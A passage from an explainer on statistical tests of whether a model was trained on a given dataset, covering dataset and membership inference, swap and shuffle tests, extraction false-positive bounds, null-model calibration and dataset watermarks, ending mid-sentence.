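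Szyller and colleagues gave a developer the owner's complete training set and let him train a model on it adversarially. The test failed to detect this, returning p-values of 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100. Allowing longer walks, with up to four times as many steps, did not help. Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the test therefore missed a developer who had used all of the owner's data, although with the same number of pictures it had flagged one who had used none.

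The critique thanks the original authors for their feedback, but they do not seem to have published a reply. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024), a later version for language models, requires that the two sets come from the same distribution and that the held-out set be strictly private. These conditions are sensible but don't answer the critique, because the CIFAR-10 experiment met the first about as closely as most owners could hope to, and its honest developer had trained on neither set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), which Maini co-wrote, reports that even a small distribution shift between sets of blog posts caused significant false-positive rates.

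### Neighbours of a training picture

Suppose the photographer drops her claim about the collection and instead accuses the developer of using one picture, the lighthouse. She now needs membership inference to distinguish it from very similar pictures.

Rezaei and Liu measured how often five attacks wrongly flag pictures that resemble a classifier's training data. They trained small classifiers on standard image datasets and took the training pictures that each attack flagged most confidently. Then they looked for outside pictures of the same class that the classifier represented internally in nearly the same way. For CIFAR-10 they searched CINIC, a larger collection with the same categories. At its strictest setting, one of the stronger attacks wrongly flagged 0.011% of ordinary outside pictures and about 1.1% of the close neighbours, a rate a hundred times as high. For another attack, on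 a less accurate classifier, the rates were 0.003% and about 5%.

An attack that flags 1% of neighbours is still right about the other 99%, so the ratios make it look worse than the rates do. But in Rezaei and Liu's imagined trial, the developer chooses which neighbours to show the judge, and he can also make some. Rezaei and Liu tested this by taking pictures from outside the training set that were similar to a flagged picture and of the same class, then altering their pixels until the classifier's internal representation of them nearly matched that of the flagged picture. On CIFAR-100, this raised the stronger attack's false-positive rate from 0.03% to about 11%, although changes of that size left visible traces.

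Rezaei and Liu compare the problem with one in firearms evidence. In older studies, examiners matched a cartridge to a set of guns that always included the right one, and their false-positive rate was 0.02%. When a later study allowed the right gun to be missing, the rate was 1.5%. Evaluations of membership inference usually include every training picture, so they rarely test the case where the disputed picture was absent but a similar one was present. DNA analysts address the same issue by calculating the probability of a chance match for the relevant population. By analogy, the photographer should measure the false-positive rate on other pictures of lighthouses like hers, since a rate measured on fishing boats is a poor guide to the rate on lighthouses.

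Rezaei and Liu conclude that the attacks identify "memorized subpopulations", meaning groups of similar pictures, but don't reliably show which picture in the group the developer used. This matters little to the photographer if the lighthouse stands on a private island and only she has ever photographed it, because evidence that the developer used some picture of it is then nearly as good as evidence that he used hers. But if thousands of tourists photograph the lighthouse from the same car park, a positive result is only very weak evidence that he used her picture. Rezaei and Liu accept membership inference as a reason to investigate further, but not as proof on its own that a developer used a particular picture.

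All of this dates from 2022, and the classifiers were small and badly overfitted. One had 98% accuracy on its training pictures and 75% on new ones. Better attacks still have the neighbour problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested LiRA, an attack that compares the suspect model with reference models, on news articles. They set its false-positive rate to 1% using models trained on neither the article nor any near-duplicate of it. LiRA then flagged 99.7% of articles that were absent from the training data but had near-duplicates in it. In classification, when the training set contained faithful near-copies, attempts to tell whether it also contained the exact item did little better than chance.

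An owner who counts near-copies as her data avoids part of this problem, but not the part caused by other people's pictures of the same scene. *What Really Is a Member?* shows that, for language models, someone who plants chosen items in the training data can make membership tests fail even when close neighbours count as members.

### Measurements since 2025

There are few recent measurements of how often these tests wrongly flag image classifiers. Nobody seems to have repeated Szyller and colleagues' CIFAR experiment on a current classifier. *VICTOR* (2025), which proposes marks for video datasets, lists high false-positive rates and heavy querying as the usual problems of tests on unmarked data, but only as background, without a new measurement.

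Researchers usually get their comparison data by splitting a dataset they already have. Zhao and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, giving one part to the developer and the other to the tester. A random split makes the comparison fair, so error rates measured this way don't apply to a photographer who has to find her own comparison pictures.

Studies that do vary the comparison data show that it affects the results. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) removed a whole class of pictures from the tester's data, then tested pictures of that class. RMIA, a widely used attack, overstated the model's confidence on the missing class and so produced more false positives. A photographer who calibrated her test without any pictures of lighthouses could get false positives on her lighthouse pictures for the same reason. Official splits can also make the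 comparison unfair. According to *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026), the training and test pictures in iWildCam, a wildlife-camera collection, can't be treated as independent draws from one distribution, even in a version of the split that removes the deliberate difference in location. That study corrects for differences between members and non-members, but the correction fails when the groups have too little in common. When it was applied to a comparison of Enron emails with a spam collection, no evidence of leakage remained.

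Choosing the comparison pictures more carefully can help. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) compares each tested picture with the most similar test pictures of the same class, measuring similarity with CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors. This method beat an established auditing method in most of the paper's scenarios. It also makes some use of the neighbour problem, since it compares a lighthouse with other lighthouses. But it requires a test set that is known to be outside the training data and from the same distribution, which an outsider seldom has.

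*SoK* (2024), a survey of dataset auditing, found that almost every method requires either changes to the dataset or an auxiliary dataset. *DataGuard* (2026), a test for unmarked data, still compares the owner's data with auxiliary data from outside the training set.

In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to make a variation of each of the owner's pictures, to stand in for the missing held-out set. Generated pictures can be recognized by their fine detail, so they also pass the originals through part of the same generator to give them similar detail. The method then estimates what share of the owner's pictures the developer used. On one of the five image generators they tested, the average error was about six percentage points.

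However, the method has not been shown to protect an honest developer from a false accusation. Łapacz and colleagues tested true shares from just above zero to 100% but left out zero itself, because they said existing dataset inference already covers that case. Existing dataset inference needs the real held-out pictures that their method was meant to replace. If the estimate were off by the average of six percentage points, a developer who had used none of the photographer's 1,000 pictures could appear to have used 60.

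## Testing a language model on unmarked text

The photographer also writes a blog about the coast she photographs, and she suspects that another company trained a language model on it. Text gives her more to measure than pictures did. If the service reveals token probabilities, a single post yields hundreds of numbers. A language model can also repeat her sentences word for word. But she published the posts without marks, so she still has to work out how a model that wasn't trained on them would handle them.

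### Pooling 52 weak scores

Maini and colleagues adapted dataset inference to language models in 2024. The version for classifiers relied on an image's distance from the decision boundary. For text, researchers had already proposed many membership scores, none of them reliable. The simplest is perplexity. Min-K%, a refinement, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, because any competent model can predict the easy ones. Other scores compare the text's perplexity with the perplexity of a copy full of typos, the text's perplexity under a second model, or the text's compressed size.

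Maini and colleagues tried these scores on Pythia, a family of open models, using texts from the Pile, the public collection it was trained on. No score worked on every kind of text. For example, one that replaces words with synonyms did well on philosophy papers but worse than chance on medical abstracts. Their method therefore computes 52 scores and learns from the data how much weight to give each.

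To use it, the photographer needs her published posts and a set of similar posts that nobody else has seen. She divides each group into two parts, A and B, and computes the 52 scores for every text. On part A she fits a linear regression to predict 0 for published texts and 1 for unpublished ones, which gives her a weight for each score. On part B she uses those weights to combine each text's scores into one number, then runs a t-test to check whether the published texts have a lower average. She needs different texts for the two steps because a regression with 52 weights can separate almost any two small groups of text by chance.

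The result still depends on how the texts happened to fall into A and B, so Maini and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random divisions and combined the ten p-values:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀).

This rule is cautious. Ten p-values of 0.5 combine to 0.999, and the ten must average about 0.01 for the combined value to fall below 0.1.

With 1,000 texts from each group, the combined p-value was below 0.1 for the training texts of all 20 subsets of the Pile, and often around 10⁻³⁰. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. No p-value fell below 0.1 when Maini and colleagues compared two halves of the validation texts, which Pythia's developers had not used for training.

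The method needs the model's loss on each text, which many services don't reveal. Maini and colleagues imagine a neutral third party, such as a law enforcement agency, that obtains the losses and runs the test. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) proposes a variant for services that return only text but allow fine-tuning. The dataset's owner fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the dataset and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The change tends to be larger if the text was in the original training data.

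### When the two sets of text differ

The published and held-out texts must come from the same distribution, and the developer must never have had the held-out texts. The Pile meets both conditions because its makers set aside validation texts from each source.

Maini and colleagues also showed that Min-K% can appear to detect training data when the first condition fails. Its AUC was about 0.7 on WikiMIA, a benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles from before a model's training with articles written from 2023 onwards. The AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training set, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers then replaced the older articles with equally old Wikipedia articles from the Pile's validation set, which had not been in Pythia's training data. The AUC was again about 0.7 even though neither group had been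 in training, so Min-K% had been distinguishing old articles from new ones.

One precaution is to take both sets from one author, writing on one subject in one period. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* tested this with 1,400 posts by a single blogger. The posts were divided at random into a training set, a set that represented the author's published work, and a held-out set. A Pythia model was fine-tuned on the training set alone, and dataset inference was run on the other two. Although the model had trained on neither, the test gave a false positive all five times it was run, with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 text sequences per post. The p-value was 0.002 with five sequences per post and below 0.001 in the other four tests.

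They attribute this to a small distribution shift, because each post has its own topic and vocabulary. That can't be the whole explanation, because they divided the posts at random and a t-test is supposed to allow for chance differences. A likelier cause is that the test treated sequences, rather than posts, as independent samples. Twenty-five passages from the same post resemble each other, so they carry much less information than 25 passages from different posts. If their scores had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average would be 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8 times what the t-test assumes, and a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would really be about 25%.

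The regression can make this worse if parts A and B contain passages from the same posts. It can learn from A to associate the harbour with the published group, then classify passages in B as published because they mention the harbour. The photographer could avoid both problems by keeping each post whole, in A or in B, and counting it once, but she would then have far fewer texts to test.

A dishonest owner could also exploit the weakness on purpose, by submitting held-out text that differs from her published work.

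### Synthetic held-out text

Most bloggers have no unpublished posts comparable to their published ones. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* proposes generating a substitute. The blogger cuts her published posts into sequences of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them, and fine-tunes her own language model on some of them. She splits each remaining sequence in two and has the model write a new ending for the first half. The real endings serve as the published text and the generated endings as the held-out text. Both endings in a pair continue the same opening, so they should match in subject and position.

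A small classifier trained to tell the generated endings from the real ones did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 52%, compared with 99% for GPT-4's paraphrases of the text. But the endings were still not good enough for ordinary dataset inference, which returned p-values below 0.001 whether or not the model had trained on the text.

The researchers therefore added a correction, which uses two classifiers. Both try to tell generated endings from real ones. The first, c_text, sees only the words. The second, c_comb, also sees the suspect model's membership scores. Each returns the probability that an ending is generated, so for a pair with real ending x and generated ending x′, the difference c(x′) − c(x) measures how well the classifier separates them. The null hypothesis is that the membership scores don't help:

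E[c_comb(x′) − c_comb(x)] ≤ E[c_text(x′) − c_text(x)].

If the suspect model trained on the real endings, its scores should make the separation easier than the words alone do. Generated text tends to be simpler than human writing, and so to have lower perplexity. The regression could learn from this difference to treat high perplexity as a sign of training, so the method forces every weight to be positive.

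On the blog, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts used in training and 0.13 for posts that were not. On 16 subsets of the Pile, it detected all 16 sets of training text at the 5% level and wrongly flagged none of the 16 sets of unused text. The paper's text reports p-values above 0.1 for unused text, but its table lists four between 0.06 and 0.09. At the 10% level that Maini and colleagues used for the original method, those four would have been false positives.

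The corrected null hypothesis also differs slightly from "not trained on the data". Language models are good at detecting machine-made text, and a large suspect model may detect differences that a small text classifier misses. Its scores would then help to separate the pairs even if it had never been trained on the real endings. The false-positive guarantee therefore depends on how good the first classifier is, or on generated text that is almost indistinguishable from real text.

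### An independent audit

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, June 2026) tests these methods at the scale of a typical benchmark. Of its 335 evaluations across 25 models, 201 were correct.

For the synthetic method, they took 2,000 texts from each of four subsets of the Pile and tested four sizes of Pythia on both training and validation text. The method was right in 12 of 32 cases, all of them validation text that it correctly did not flag as training data. It missed every set of training text. They then repeated the final test with held-out texts released by the original researchers, who had trained the generator on nearly all of each subset.

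| | Small scale | Full scale |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the text-only classifier | 0.79–0.90 | 0.51–0.57 |
| Training sets detected | 0 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Validation sets wrongly flagged | 4 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The first row explains most of the difference. Trained on only 2,000 texts, the generator wrote endings that a classifier could easily recognise. When a classifier can separate the pairs that well from the words alone, membership scores add little, and the test misses real training. But in the four false accusations, all on posts from the forum Hacker News, the membership scores raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.93, although the models had not trained on those posts. The scores must have reflected some difference between real and generated text that the text classifier had missed.

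Zarzecki and colleagues blame the small amount of text. Their small-scale run also generated endings of 128 tokens, while the original method limited whole sequences to 64 tokens because its generator produced better endings when they were short. The full-scale rerun changed both the amount of text and the length, so it can't separate their effects.

Better synthetic text did not fully restore the method's performance either. At full scale, it still missed the training text from Common Crawl and Stack Exchange at every model size, although the original paper reported p-values of 0.002 and below 0.001 for those two sources on a Pythia model of similar size. Zarzecki and colleagues ran every method with default settings and only four membership scores, which may explain some of the gap. For the photographer, a false accusation is a bigger worry than a miss, and the full-scale tests produced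 no false accusations in 16 tries. But with a few hundred posts, her case would be much closer to the small-scale tests.

The original method, which uses real held-out text, did much better on the same Pile subsets, with 28 of 32 cases correct and no false positives. It failed when Zarzecki and colleagues applied it to benchmarks. They tested three sizes of OLMo 2, whose developer had trained it on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on those of MMLU or of DROP, a reading test. They used each benchmark's official test questions as the held-out text. The method flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks at all three sizes, so three of its nine positive results were correct and six were false.

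This is probably because benchmark makers don't always split their questions at random. Test questions may be harder than training questions or come from a different source, so an auditor who treats the two as interchangeable makes the same mistake as the photographer did with her unposted frames.

Zarzecki and colleagues also tested CoDeC, which doesn't use held-out text. It puts one item from the dataset in front of another and checks whether the extra context lowers the model's confidence. Context from a familiar dataset should help little, so a high share of drops suggests that the model was trained on that dataset. On the Pile, CoDeC gave high scores to both training and validation texts, so it can suggest that a model has seen a certain kind of text but can't show which texts.

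### Exact tests from a random split

All of these failures come from comparing two groups of text that may differ for reasons other than training. If the groups were chosen at random, the owner can calculate exactly how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one she sees.

Suppose the photographer writes six new posts, draws three at random to publish, and keeps the other three private. A year later she measures a language model's loss per token on all six:

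| Published | Kept private |
|---|---|
| 2.1, 2.4, 2.6 | 2.5, 2.9, 3.1 |

The published posts have the lower total loss, 7.1. If the model is independent of her draw, the six losses would have been the same whichever three posts she had published. There are 20 ways to choose three posts from six, all equally likely. Only two of these sets have a total of 7.1 or less: the published set, and the set with losses 2.1, 2.4 and 2.5, which totals 7.0. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. This applies the rank lemma to 20 candidate sets instead of 100 candidate pictures.

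She needs more posts for a useful test, since six can't give a p-value below 1/20. With 20 posts, ten of them published, there are 184,756 possible draws. She doesn't have to go through them all. She can relabel the posts at random B times and compute

p = (1 + number of relabellings with a result at least as extreme) / (1 + B).

In *The Null Is the Hard Part* (October 2026), a study of image generators, Majhi and Bagchi call this a swap test and show that its false-positive rate stays within α for any statistic and any number of items. Their proof doesn't depend on the items being images, so the photographer could use the 52 scores with learned weights, as long as she relearns the weights from scratch after each relabelling. She would have to relabel whole posts, because she drew whole posts at random. The same swap would have given an exact test in the blog experiment, where the researchers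 also divided whole posts at random.

An older test for copying in image generators shows how the wrong null hypothesis can lead to a false positive. It checks whether generated samples lie closer to the training data than held-out data do. Majhi and Bagchi simulated a generator that had never seen the training data but produced unusually typical samples, close to the centre of the distribution. Such samples are near almost everything, including the training data, so the older test falsely indicated copying, with a score 9.8 standard deviations from zero. The swap test gave a p-value of 0.91, because the samples were just as close to the held-out data.

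Majhi and Bagchi also ran swap tests on real generators. One simple statistic is the share of generated pictures whose nearest neighbour is a training picture and not a held-out one. It detected all four generators that copied heavily, and it also rejected the null hypothesis for seven of 24 that copied almost nothing. Majhi and Bagchi want to detect copying, so they prefer a statistic that does not reject the null hypothesis for those seven. A data owner who wants to know whether the pictures were used would prefer the simple statistic, because those seven generators were trained on the pictures and the rejections are therefore correct.

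The photographer can't apply this test to her existing blog, because she chose what to publish on its merits rather than at random. She can start with her next posts without changing their wording, but she has to keep some of her work private for as long as she might want to test. Majhi and Bagchi faced the same problem with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator for which no random split exists. They had to assume that their comparison pictures matched, and one of their statistics suggested that the pictures didn't.

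### The order of the questions

The order of questions in a benchmark is often arbitrary, so it can serve as the random choice a test needs, even if the benchmark maker didn't intend it to. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) base a test on this order in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. A model trained on the published file may have memorised the order of the questions, and so assign it a higher probability than other orders of the same questions. A model that wasn't trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability.

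The owner joins the questions into one long text and computes its log-probability under the suspect model. She then shuffles the questions many times and computes the log-probability of each shuffle. To get a p-value, she applies the swap-test formula, counting the shuffles with a higher log-probability than the published order. If the published order beats all of 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. A p-value of one in a million would take about a million shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also propose a version that needs fewer. They cut the benchmark into about 50 blocks. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published version, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. This can produce tiny p-values from a few dozen shuffles, but its false-positive rate is only approximately right,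 while the full shuffle test's is exact.

The power of both versions was measured on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. Ten benchmarks, most with about 1,000 questions, were planted in the training data. Both versions detected every benchmark that appeared ten or more times. For one benchmark with ten copies, the full shuffle gave a p-value of 0.009, close to the lowest it could reach, and the block version gave 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Neither detected any of the three benchmarks that appeared once. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four copies.

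Oren and colleagues also tested five existing models on eight public benchmarks and found little evidence that the models had been trained on that data. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. They treat this result with caution because they had run dozens of tests, and one small p-value among that many is not surprising.

The guarantee requires that every order was equally likely before publication. Files sorted by topic or difficulty violate this requirement. So do files with numbered questions, because any model assigns a higher probability to the order 1, 2, 3 than to 2, 3, 1. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU violate the requirement. They advise benchmark makers to make every order equally likely by shuffling their questions before release, and to announce that they have done so.

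A developer can easily defeat the test by shuffling the questions again before training. The published order then never appears in the training data, so the model doesn't learn to assign it a higher probability than other orders. The test's false positive rate stays within its limit, but the test has no power to detect this kind of training. It also doesn't work for the photographer, because her posts run in date order and refer back to one another, so even a model that wasn't trained on them would assign that order a higher probability.

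### Selecting individual posts

A court may want a list of the works that the developer used, which a test on a whole dataset doesn't provide. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, accepted at ICML 2026, describes a way to produce such a list while limiting the expected share of false entries. The method can use any membership score, along with a calibration set of texts that the developer can't have used.

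Suppose the photographer wants to test ten posts and has 199 calibration texts. For each post, she counts the calibration texts that look at least as much like training data, adds one and divides by 200. In order, her ten p-values are

0.005, 0.015, 0.025, 0.08, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95.

She is willing to have 10% of her list wrong on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, sets a limit of 0.01 for the smallest p-value, 0.02 for the second smallest, and so on up to 0.10 for the tenth. She finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then lists that post and every post with a smaller p-value. The third p-value, 0.025, is below its limit of 0.03. The fourth and all later ones are above their limits, so her list has three posts.

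This is stricter than necessary if the developer used many of the posts, because fewer unused posts could then be listed wrongly. The new method first estimates the share of posts used. Unused posts have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while used posts rarely have p-values near 1, so fewer p-values near 1 indicate a larger share used. The method then multiplies every p-value by the estimated share of unused posts. If the photographer's estimate were one half, her fourth p-value would fall from 0.08 to 0.04, just within its limit, and her list would grow to four posts.

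The 10% limit also protects a developer who used none of the tested items. Every entry on the list is then false, so the share of false entries is 100% if the list has any entries and 0% if it is empty. The expected share therefore equals the probability that the list has any entries, which the limit keeps at or below 10%. However, the new method's guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds as the number of tested items grows large, so ten posts would be far too few to rely on it.

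It also assumes that the calibration texts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, though they only need to score like the tested texts that the developer did not use. The paper suggests using texts written after the model's training cutoff, or private documents. On WikiMIA, the false share was 4.94% for a target of 5%, but the unused articles there are all recent, so recent calibration articles match them. The photographer's posts are all old, including any that the developer skipped. If she calibrates with new posts, the skipped ones may look like training data because they are old, as the Wikipedia articles did with Min-K%.

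Even with matching calibration texts, her list would probably be short. At a target of 10%, the method found between 0.5% and 6% of the WikiMIA articles used in training, depending on the model and the score. Those articles may have been easier to find than her posts would be because of their age.

### Word-for-word output

Suppose instead that the photographer types the first line of a post into the chatbot, and it reproduces her next three sentences word for word. She doesn't seem to need held-out text or a calibration set. Plaintiffs have used this kind of evidence in lawsuits, including *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI.

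Zhang and colleagues point out that this too is a hypothesis test, and they estimate its false-positive rate. Let x be her passage and P the set of prompts she tries. She accuses the developer if any prompt makes the model output x. For an honest model, the probability of that is at most the sum, over all the prompts, of the probability that the model answers with x. Let U be the set of plausible outputs. If they are all about equally likely, each prompt produces x with probability of about 1/|U|, where |U| is the number of outputs in the set. Adding up over |P| prompts gives

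FPR ≲ |P| / |U|.

|U| is very large for a long passage. If an author had just two reasonable choices for each of 50 tokens, there would be 2⁵⁰ plausible passages, or about 10¹⁵. If the owner tried a million prompts, the test's false-positive rate would be about one in a billion.

The formula also explains the rules of thumb that researchers already follow. They require a passage of about 50 tokens or more with high entropy, meaning that a reader could not easily guess how it continues. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", this is not evidence that it was trained on that text, because there is only one plausible continuation. Researchers also prefer short or random-looking prompts because a long prompt can reveal the answer, and a prompt that asks the model to repeat a string already contains it. According to Zhang and colleagues, extraction studies that followed these rules have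 reported no false positives.

Neither number in the formula is known exactly. Computing |U| requires deciding which continuations count as plausible, and Zhang and colleagues leave that definition open. Some continuations, such as stock phrases, proverbs and standard legal clauses, are also far more probable than most alternatives, so the formula can greatly understate the chance of an accidental match. If the author had a real choice between two options at only ten of the 50 tokens, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plausible passages, and a million prompts would make the bound useless.

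|P| sounds easier, since the photographer could count her prompts. But she has to include every attempt that failed, along with those of anyone who helped her, and she has to count each passage she tried to extract. A hundred prompts for each of 1,000 passages give her 100,000 chances of a match. If she wrote each new prompt after seeing the last answer, the relevant set also includes the prompts she would have written had the answers been different. With a long and unusual passage, none of this matters much. Understating |P| a thousandfold would turn one in a billion into one in a million.

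The bound accounts only for coincidence, but the model may have learned the photographer's three sentences from a newspaper that quoted them or another site that copied the post. Near-copies can be enough, as Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment showed. Before she accuses the developer of using her blog, she should therefore search the web for other copies of the passage and choose a passage that nobody seems to have quoted.

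## Calibrating the test on null models

The owner can keep her data fixed and compare models, instead of comparing her data with other data. In Szyller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, an honest classifier showed a gap of 1.14 between the two groups of pictures. If other honest classifiers also had gaps of around 1.1, an owner who measured them would see that a gap of 1.14 is not unusual.

### The suspect's rank

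Suppose the photographer collects 19 classifiers whose developers can't have used her 1,000 pictures. She trained some of them herself, and companies released the others before she posted anything. These are her null models. For each one, she computes the average probability that it gives to the right category on her pictures. She then does exactly the same for the suspect model, with the same pictures and the same queries. If she has M null models, her p-value is

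p = (1 + number of null models scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (M + 1).

If the suspect scores 0.94 and two of the 19 null models score 0.94 or more, p is 3/20, or 0.15. If the highest null score is 0.91, p is 1/20, or 0.05.

This p-value is valid if, whenever the suspect is honest, its score and the M null scores are exchangeable.

*Proof.* Sort the M + 1 scores from highest to lowest. If they are exchangeable and there are no ties, the suspect is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to M + 1, and p is its rank divided by M + 1. The photographer accuses if p ≤ α, which means a rank of at most α(M + 1). The number of such ranks is α(M + 1) rounded down, so the probability of an accusation is at most α. The formula counts a tie as a null model that did at least as well, so ties can only raise p. ∎

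The proof doesn't depend on how the score works, and honest models' scores don't have to be zero or follow a bell curve. The false-positive rate is an average over training runs with her pictures held fixed, as Zhang and colleagues' definition requires. Null models would also protect her from their "bad" model, the classifier that has a loss of 0 on her lighthouse in half of all honest training runs. About half of her null models would have a loss of 0 too, so her p-value would be near 0.5.

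In the rank lemma, the ranks were equally likely because the owner had drawn one candidate at random. Here the photographer has to assume that the suspect behaves as if someone had drawn it at random from a set of 20 classifiers, although nobody did.

### How many null models

With M null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so 19 null models can reach 0.05 and 99 can reach 0.01. A p-value of one in a million would require 999,999 null models. A test based on twenty coin tosses made before the dataset was published could reach about the same p-value.

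With 99 null models and a significance level of 1%, the suspect has to outscore all of them to be flagged, so one null model with an unusually high score can clear a developer who did train on the data. With 999, nine null models can score at least as high as the suspect and p is still 0.01. A larger pool also makes the false-positive rate more predictable, because the guarantee averages over the choice of null models as well as over the suspect. If the photographer keeps one pool of 99 and accuses every developer whose model beats them all, her false-positive rate is 1% on average over possible pools, but about one pool in 20 would give her a rate above 3%.

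Researchers often check a test in another way, by running it on honest models and counting the false accusations. If the true rate is r and the n honest models are independent, the test flags none of them with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of r that makes this probability 5%. For 40 honest models and no false accusations,

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%.

A test that makes no false accusations on 40 models not trained on the dataset could still wrongly accuse one honest developer in 14. To lower the upper limit on the false accusation rate to 1%, the researchers would need to test 299 such models without a single false accusation. The limit applies only to suspect models that resemble the ones tested.

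### What the owner doesn't know about the suspect

Exchangeability requires that, if none of the M + 1 models was trained on the photographer's data, it makes no difference which one she calls the suspect. To build such a pool, she would need to know the suspect's architecture, data sources and training recipe, and companies rarely publish all three.

Suppose the company's classifier is larger than any of hers and was trained on a hundred times as many pictures. It will probably give a higher probability to the right category on almost any photograph, including hers. If it beats all 99 of her null models for that reason, p is 0.01 even though the company never trained on her pictures. Null models released before she took her pictures are the ones she can trust most, but they are especially likely to cause this error because they are old and comparatively weak.

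A similar error can occur even if the architectures match. If the developer licensed the stock agency's pictures of her stretch of coast, and her null models learned from lighthouses elsewhere, the suspect will do better on her pictures than any null model does. She could correct for this by training the null models on the agency's pictures too, but she doesn't know that the agency exists. Adding more null models of the same kind would make the false accusation look stronger, lowering the p-value from 0.05 with 19 null models to 0.001 with 999.

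She might save money by downloading 99 public classifiers that hobbyists fine-tuned from one base model. If the suspect comes from a different base, and the base largely determines the score, the 99 null models provide little more information than one. There is about an even chance that the suspect's base does better on her pictures than the null models' base. When it does, the suspect beats all 99, so a test with a nominal false positive rate of 1% has a real rate of about 50%. If her null models came in equal numbers from ten bases, the rate would still be about one in 11. Using a single base does no harm if the suspect comes from it too, since the models can then differ only in what happened after the base was finished.

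### A watermark checked against 100 classifiers

*CertDW* (Qiao, Li et al., 2025) uses null models to test for a watermark in an image dataset. Before publishing, the owner adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to 10% of the pictures and labels them with one target category. A classifier trained on the dataset tends to learn to assign that category to any picture containing the trigger. A dishonest developer could try to hide this by adding noise to every picture that users submit, so *CertDW* measures how well the trigger still works under noise.

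For the suspect model, they take one picture from each category, add the trigger, and make 1,024 noisy copies. They record how often the classifier gives the target category for each picture and keep the lowest share, which they call the watermark robustness, W. For each null model, they take one picture per category without the trigger and make noisy copies the same way. They average how often the model gives each category and keep the largest average. They then compare W with these null scores using a method based on conformal prediction, which uses ranks much as the formula above does.

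However, the method breaks the first rule of the procedure, which is to score the null models in exactly the same way as the suspect. An honest suspect's W comes from pictures with the trigger, while the null scores come from a different calculation on pictures without it. These scores are not exchangeable even if the models are otherwise identical, so the proof's bound on the false-positive rate doesn't apply.

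The method also discards the highest 20% of the null scores. Qiao and colleagues regard these scores as outliers that result from training the null models on too little data and would make the test too cautious. With 100 null models and a nominal significance level of 5%, their rule accuses the suspect if W exceeds at least 76 of the 100 scores. If the scores were exchangeable, this rule would accuse an honest suspect about 25% of the time, because 25 of the 101 possible ranks for W meet the threshold. Qiao and colleagues found that in most cases the false-positive rate rose as they discarded more null scores.

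The theorem behind the word "certified" concerns detection. Let t be the cutoff that W has to exceed, and R the size of the trigger, measured as the Euclidean length of the change in pixel values. A developer who alters a submitted picture by up to R could erase the trigger completely. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best possible test between two distributions, gives the lowest probability that the target category could then have under noise. If that probability is still above t, the theorem guarantees detection. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Qiao and colleagues give the condition

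W > Φ(R/σ) + t.

Their triggers on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, were about 0.6 in size. With σ = 1.5, Φ(0.6/1.5) = Φ(0.4) is about 0.66, so W had to exceed the cutoff by 0.66. More noise lowers this margin, but never below one half.

The theorem's null hypothesis is that the model *was* trained on the watermarked data. A type I error, which a significance level normally limits, therefore means failing to catch a developer who used the dataset. Qiao and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a missed infringement may do more harm than a false claim, because a legal investigation after the test could clear an innocent developer. The theorem does not help an owner limit false accusations.

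She has to rely on the measured rates. Qiao and colleagues made 50 watermarks for each dataset and type of trigger. Depending on the trigger, the noise and the dataset, the test detected 48% to 98% of the watermarks, and 6% to 90% met the theorem's condition. They also ran the test on 50 classifiers that had not been trained on the watermarked data. At the nominal 5% level, it flagged 4% to 6% on CIFAR-10 and 6% to 12% on GTSRB. The 12% is six classifiers out of 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5% to 24%, so the true rate could be the nominal 5% or more than four times that.

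In a further experiment on GTSRB, the null models had different architectures from the suspect models, and the test still detected watermarks. But the suspects had all trained on watermarked data, so the experiment didn't measure how often a mismatch leads to a false accusation, which matters more to an owner who is guessing at the architecture.

### Null models from the same family

*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the procedure much more closely, but to trace an evaluator's scores rather than a dataset. In its scenario, a company sells access to an AI system that grades answers from 0 to 100, and another developer uses the grades to train a language model. The language model writes every answer itself, so it never trains on the company's text.

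To leave a trace, the company has its evaluator add five points to good answers that show certain habits and subtract five from good answers that show the opposite. One habit is using double quotation marks in program code instead of single ones. Another is beginning the end of a mathematical solution with "Therefore" instead of "So". The company later gives the suspect model new problems and computes

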